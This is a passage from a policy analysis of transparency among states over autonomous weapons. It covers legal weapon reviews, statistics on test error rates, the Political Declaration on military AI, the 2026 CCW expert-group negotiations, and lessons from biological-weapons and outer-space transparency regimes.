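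His conclusion rests on experience with conventional munitions. He argues that a weapon's existence is usually less sensitive than its use in a particular operation, and that reviews cover only the weapon. Autonomy weakens this argument because reviewers need to know much more about the intended use. Buchan (2026), a professor of international law, argues that reviews should also help commanders understand how to use technologies such as AI lawfully. Such a review of the loitering munition might specify the terrain, the targets and the situations in which the software becomes unreliable. Commanders need that information, but an enemy could also use it, and a public version without it would omit most of what worries neighbouring states.

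Legal exposure could also be a reason to withhold a review, though Boddens Hosang does not mention it. In the Excalibur opinion, the working group noted that Dutch artillery fire at the battle of Chora, in Afghanistan, was a central issue in a court case. The opinion also gives the 260-metre figure for ordinary shells, which the claimants' lawyers could quote.

### The Australian expert meetings

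Governments can also explain their reviews to one another's officials. The Australian Defence Force hosted a meeting for this purpose in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. Sanders and Cavdarski report that researchers had examined the written submissions to the Geneva talks from 2013 to 2023 and found little development in what states said about legal reviews. The researchers condensed the submissions into 18 points, which participants from governments, universities and industry expanded into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice". According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, participants also concluded that better transparency and information-sharing were key to getting more states to conduct reviews.

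The second meeting was also in Sydney, on 16–18 April 2024. Experts attended from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the first day, government experts described how their countries conduct reviews, including reviews of military AI. The group then discussed topics such as the role of industry, the security of the weapons and how much to share. The official report, whose summary is reproduced in *Weapons* (barnoldlaw, 2024), presents sharing review practices as a confidence-building measure and describes the participants as a community of "like-minded States".

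That description points to the meetings' main weakness as a way of reassuring rivals. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among the eight, who had little reason to fear one another's weapons. Officials elsewhere can read the report's summary of national practices, but they could not question the presenters.

Australia later submitted a working paper on the meetings to the expert group, which UNODA lists under August 2024. In March 2025 it convened a third meeting, this time in Geneva. Government experts again presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and the exchange was still voluntary. Sanders and Cavdarski had raised the possibility of a permanent mechanism. The closest thing to one may be a UN portal for sharing information on legal reviews, which UNODA said in 2024 it expected to open in 2025.

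### What a test result can mean

Dutch reviewers of the Excalibur shell could compare how far shells landed from an aim point. To review the loitering munition, they would need to know how often it attacks the wrong target, which only tests can show. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI that it tests weapons because this is prudent military practice, and generally not because it thinks international law requires it. Some test results still become public. One of the two sources for the Dutch opinion on Excalibur was a 2007 report from the Pentagon's operational testing office.

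Suppose the army runs 300 independent trials of the munition, and the munition never attacks anything it should have spared. If the true chance of a wrongful engagement in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for p = 1%. A reader can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. One wrongful engagement in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%. The army would need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement to lower the limit to 0.1%.

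The risk implied by a 1% error rate depends on what the army counts as a trial. If a trial is an encounter with one civilian vehicle, a munition that passes 50 such vehicles before it finds a tank has about a 40% chance of attacking one of them first. If a trial is a whole flight over normal traffic, the same rate means one wrongful attack in a hundred flights.

The trials also have to be independent. If the army flew 30 times over each of ten scenes, and the munition always reacted to a scene in the same way, the 300 flights would count as only ten trials. Ten trials without an error put the error rate below about 26%. Even 300 independent trials in a summer desert would not establish the error rate in a snowy town.

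A published figure therefore needs several details alongside it, some of which would help an enemy defeat the munition.

| Detail | What a foreign reader learns | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a trial and as an error | What the percentage measures | Hardly at all |
| Software version, and results of every test series | Whether the army fielded what it tested, and whether it left out bad results | Hardly at all, unless the version has a known flaw |
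| Terrain, weather and light | Whether the figure applies near the reader's own border | Move vehicles in conditions the army did not test |
| Civilian vehicles in the trials | Whether the munition had to tell buses and tractors from targets | Disguise tanks as vehicles it reliably spares |
| Decoys and jamming | Whether the munition still spares civilians when someone tries to deceive it | Copy the methods that worked |
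| Share of real targets attacked | Whether it avoided errors by rarely attacking at all | Learn how often vehicles escape, and why |

A government could publish the first two details without losing much military advantage. Those details alone would expose some misleading claims, such as a clean result that the army picked from several test series. Terrain and weather are harder to disclose, but an enemy may learn little from a broad description such as "open desert, daylight" that it would not have guessed. The results with decoys and jamming are the most dangerous to publish, but they also matter a great deal to a neighbour, because in a war someone will try to deceive the munition.

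A classified annex, like those Boddens Hosang describes for legal reviews, would keep the dangerous details from the public. The army could show the annex to allies, who might then trust the munition more. A rival would see only the public part, so it could not tell whether the error rate holds in the conditions the army left out.

### Brazil's proposal for a shared vocabulary

Governments that exchange test figures could still misunderstand each other if they define "engagement" or "supervised" differently. Participants at the second Sydney meeting also discussed a lexicon of key terms. Brazil's March 2024 working paper to the expert group discussed using a technical standard, IEEE 7007-2021, as a "building block" for confidence-building measures on autonomous weapons.

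The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that issues technical standards, published this standard in November 2021. It consists of ontologies, which are formal sets of concepts and definitions, with axioms that specify how the concepts relate. IEEE (2021) suggests using it as a reference taxonomy so that people from robotics, ethics and related fields can communicate precisely. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers can also use ontologies in design to help a system meet safety or ethical requirements. *Beyond Industry* (Prestes and Houghtaling, 2025) reports that people have promoted and cited the standard well beyond the usual audience for technical standards, but this does not show that any two governments have used it to exchange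 information about weapons.

A shared vocabulary would help most where governments use the same label for different things, as Germany and the Netherlands do with autonomous weapons. With common terms for functions, each government could report that a system detects, selects or engages targets without an operator's approval, and leave aside whether to call it autonomous. A common definition of a trial would let readers compare test figures from different armies.

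IEEE wrote the standard for robotics and automation in general, so states would probably have to add military terms such as "wrongful engagement". To define that term, they would have to agree on which attacks are wrongful. Definitions also cannot show whether a reported figure is true or how much human control the law requires. Germany and the Netherlands could describe the Patriot missile-defence system in identical terms and still disagree about whether a ban on autonomous weapons should cover it.

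## Joint promises of openness and how such promises have been kept

A government that publishes its policy or legal reviews on its own initiative can stop at any time. Some governments have therefore promised one another to be open, so that each has grounds to ask for information the others have not released. The promise most closely related to autonomous weapons is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department launched this non-binding text at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it later that year.

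### The Political Declaration

The law firm Akin Gump counts ten measures in the Declaration (*State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). States should, for example, use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within the law, have senior officials oversee its high-consequence uses, test it throughout its working life, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The preamble, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, adds that forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

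After listing its measures, the Declaration has endorsing states promise to "make public their commitment to this Declaration" and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". A state keeps the first promise by letting the State Department list its name. The second has no deadline, no set form and no office to receive the information, and each government decides what is appropriate. Because the Declaration covers every military use of AI, a state could also publish information only about software that schedules truck repairs, and none about weapons.

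By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Declaration, as Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Akin Gump counted 54 in March 2024, and the total reached 58 by the end of that year. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were not among them. Israel was also missing from the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) issued in November 2023. Most of the endorsers are allies or partners of the United States with little reason to fear one another's weapons. Greece and Türkiye, which are both on the list, are an exception because they have a long history of military confrontation. A Greek official could cite the Declaration when asking Türkiye how it tests its drones, but could not claim that Türkiye was late in publishing any particular document.

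Some endorsers have published relevant material, but it is hard to credit the Declaration for it. The Netherlands began releasing its legal opinions in 2020, and the United States revised Directive 3000.09 a month before the Declaration was launched in The Hague. The British directive on dependable AI came out a year after the United Kingdom endorsed the Declaration, but a defence ministry buying AI would need such a directive anyway.

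The endorsing states have talked more than they have published. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, at least six of which had not endorsed the Declaration. According to Akin Gump, the endorsing states planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Austria is also one of the leading supporters of a treaty, so at least one government saw no conflict between the Declaration and a treaty.

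It is unclear how firmly the United States still supports the Declaration in 2026. The Trump administration has ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, but a government could do both and still honour a non-binding text. The greater danger is neglect, because the Declaration has no secretariat and its meetings depend on a government being willing to organise them.

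### What the expert group asked states to share

China, Russia, India and Pakistan all belong to the CCW, so its expert group could reach states that the Declaration did not. The group's draft at the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained one sentence on openness between states. It encouraged "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial restrictions. The group had agreed to nearly the same thing more than two years earlier, in 2023.

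Other parts of the draft described documents that a worried neighbouring state would want to read. States should give their personnel guidance on using the weapons, such as "policies, doctrine, and procedures". They should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They must also have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. The draft did not require states to disclose any of these documents, so a state could do all this while keeping them classified.

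The group negotiated the final text between 31 August and 4 September 2026. On 3 September the delegates went through most of it paragraph by paragraph, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States wanted to remove the word "must" from the paragraph on legal reviews. It also said it could not accept a subparagraph on reviewing modified weapons, which would apply if engineers retrained a loitering munition's recognition software. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, objected to wording taken from the protocol's Article 36. No speaker criticised the idea of exchanging practices, but states that do not accept a duty to review may have few practices to exchange.

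Russia asked to weaken the paragraph on national measures so that states would only be "encouraged to" take them. It also wanted to delete "rules of engagement" from the examples, because its armed forces use other documents under other names. The chair had expected this objection and pointed out that the phrase was only an example. Still, if every state were asked for its rules of engagement in a questionnaire, Russia could truthfully answer "none", and readers would learn nothing about when Russian commanders may launch a weapon.

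The delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon should be traceable. A speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the subparagraph containing the term, while Pakistan argued that states could not ensure accountability without traceability. Traceability also matters for openness after an accident. If a drone strikes a radar across the border and its owner has kept no record of what the software detected, it cannot show the neighbour that the drone malfunctioned.

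### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with the official clock stopped while talks ran past midnight. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it contained a definition, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. Austria replied that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

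Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to traceability, predictability, reliability, explainability, ethics, or design and development. The chair had already removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

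The text still included legal reviews hours before its adoption. Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions the voluntary exchange of review practices, so they do not show whether the adopted text kept that sentence. Even if it did, Türkiye reads the report narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that afternoon that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A government could share a great deal about its procedures and test results without disclosing any of these, but the statement indicates that Türkiye does not expect to have to share much with other states.

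The agreed definition may help foreign readers more than any clause on exchange. In December 2025 it covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The loitering munition that searches a set area for any armoured vehicle falls into the second category, as it does under the US directive. Governments that publish policies could now refer to one definition, which would spare readers confusion like that caused by the German and Dutch definitions.

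States may not all read the definition the same way. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The December draft also left room to change the definition later or exclude certain types of system, and Türkiye stressed in September that the wording did not prejudge future understandings.

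### Two more years

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. At the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

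The delay matters for openness because several governments, including France and Italy, had tied information exchange to a future instrument. On the new timetable, that exchange could hardly begin before late 2028. Until then, governments that want regular disclosure can look at how two older schemes have worked.

### Yearly returns on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year instead. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991 and revised them in 2011, and completed forms are now due each 15 April. The table lists some of the forms and shows what a similar report on autonomous weapons could contain.

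| Form | What a party declares | Possible counterpart for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes | Development and testing programmes |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Attacks on unintended targets |
| E | Laws and regulations | National policy and legal review procedure |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Weapons already fielded or retired |

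For decades, until the early 2020s, fewer than half of the parties submitted a return in any given year. Each government decides whether to publish its returns, and many are open only to other parties. The United States began posting its returns online in 2010.

Incomplete returns have been a worse problem than low participation. The Soviet Union submitted returns from 1987 while it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted to an offensive programme in its 1992 return, but gave too little detail to satisfy the United States and the United Kingdom. The three governments agreed that September to visits to one another's facilities, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s with the main questions unresolved. The United States has continued to complain in its compliance reports that Russia's returns do not show whether it dismantled the whole programme.

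The returns can also increase suspicion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, citing gaps in their returns as part of its case. Both countries denied the accusation, and a formal meeting of the parties that September ended without agreement. More complete returns might have removed one of Russia's arguments, but they probably would not have persuaded it.

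The parties have so far failed to agree on anything stronger. A working group on strengthening the convention ended its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

This record is discouraging for autonomous weapons, because openness should have been easier for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them, so anyone who finds an offensive programme in a party's return knows that it is illegal. No comparable rule covers most autonomous weapons, which is why Pakistan objects to openness without a treaty.

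### Promises about outer space

In 2013 a UN group of 15 governmental experts, with a Russian chairman and members from China and the United States, recommended voluntary openness about activities in space. It advised states to publish their space policies and information on military space spending, to give notice of launches and risky manoeuvres, and to invite visits to launch sites. It also advised them to warn others before deliberately breaking up an object in orbit. The UN General Assembly encouraged states to carry out the recommendations.

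The experts introduced no annual form or deadline, so nobody can count how many states comply. Several governments have published space strategies, but a strategy can leave out the military programme that worries its readers. China's white papers on space, for instance, mainly cover exploration, science and civilian services.

An older treaty on registering space objects shows more clearly how a state can comply while disclosing very little. Parties must give the UN each object's orbit and general function. Russia has long registered military satellites with a stock phrase to the effect that they carry out tasks for its defence ministry. The entry meets the requirement, but a foreign officer cannot tell from it whether the satellite takes photographs or follows other satellites.

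Russia put the recommendation on deliberate break-ups to its hardest test in November 2021, when it destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile. The strike created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. American officials said that Russia had not warned them. Other governments detected the break-up at once because they track objects in orbit, but they have no similar way to detect that an army has loosened the limits on a drone's software.

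### When only one side publishes

Critics can object that voluntary openness is one-sided, because governments already inclined to publish will do so while their rivals publish nothing. The rivals would then learn how the open states' weapons behave without revealing anything about their own.

The membership of the Political Declaration supports this objection, and so does the response to the United States' promise in April 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. More than thirty other states made the same promise, but most of them had no such tests planned. Russia and China, the two states that worried Washington most, did not join.

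A state can gain some of the benefits of publishing its policy even if its rival publishes nothing. If it has published a shutdown rule for stray drones and its neighbour believes the rule, it is safer after an accident. It could still misread the neighbour's drones, so one-sided publication removes only part of the risk.

The risk of one-sided openness depends on what the state discloses. Revealing procedures carries little risk, but a rival could gain a great deal from learning exactly how a drone detects that it has left its area. The rival might then send the drone false navigation signals to make it shut down over its proper target. A government can publish the rule and withhold the method, but readers then have to trust that the method works.

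A common form would also put pressure on states that have not reported. The Declaration sets no deadlines, so nobody can say which states are late. The Biological Weapons Convention does have common forms, and anyone with access to the list of returns can see which governments have sent nothing. The forms include a simple way to report having nothing to declare, so even a country without relevant laboratories can answer in minutes.

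Economists have studied a process, called unravelling, that makes silence informative. Suppose states are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 10 by how tightly they control their autonomous weapons, and readers at first assume that a silent state scores the average of 5. Every state above 5 then gains by publishing. The states still silent average 2.5, so those above 2.5 gain by publishing too, and this continues until only the lowest-scoring states have reason to stay silent.

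The argument works only if readers can check what states publish. Otherwise, a state that scores 1 can publish the same policy as a state that scores 9, and readers have no reason to treat either document as proof. The argument also requires readers to know that a silent state has something to hide. Many governments that skip their biological returns are short of staff or have little to report, so a missing return is weak evidence of a secret programme.

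Russia, China and the United States all submit the biological returns, which counts against the claim that rivals will always stay silent. A yearly form on autonomous weapons might get the same three governments to answer the same questions, if its wording allowed for differences such as Russia's missing "rules of engagement". The open states could then compare their rivals' answers with their own, but the Soviet returns of the late 1980s are a reason not to rely on those answers without other evidence.
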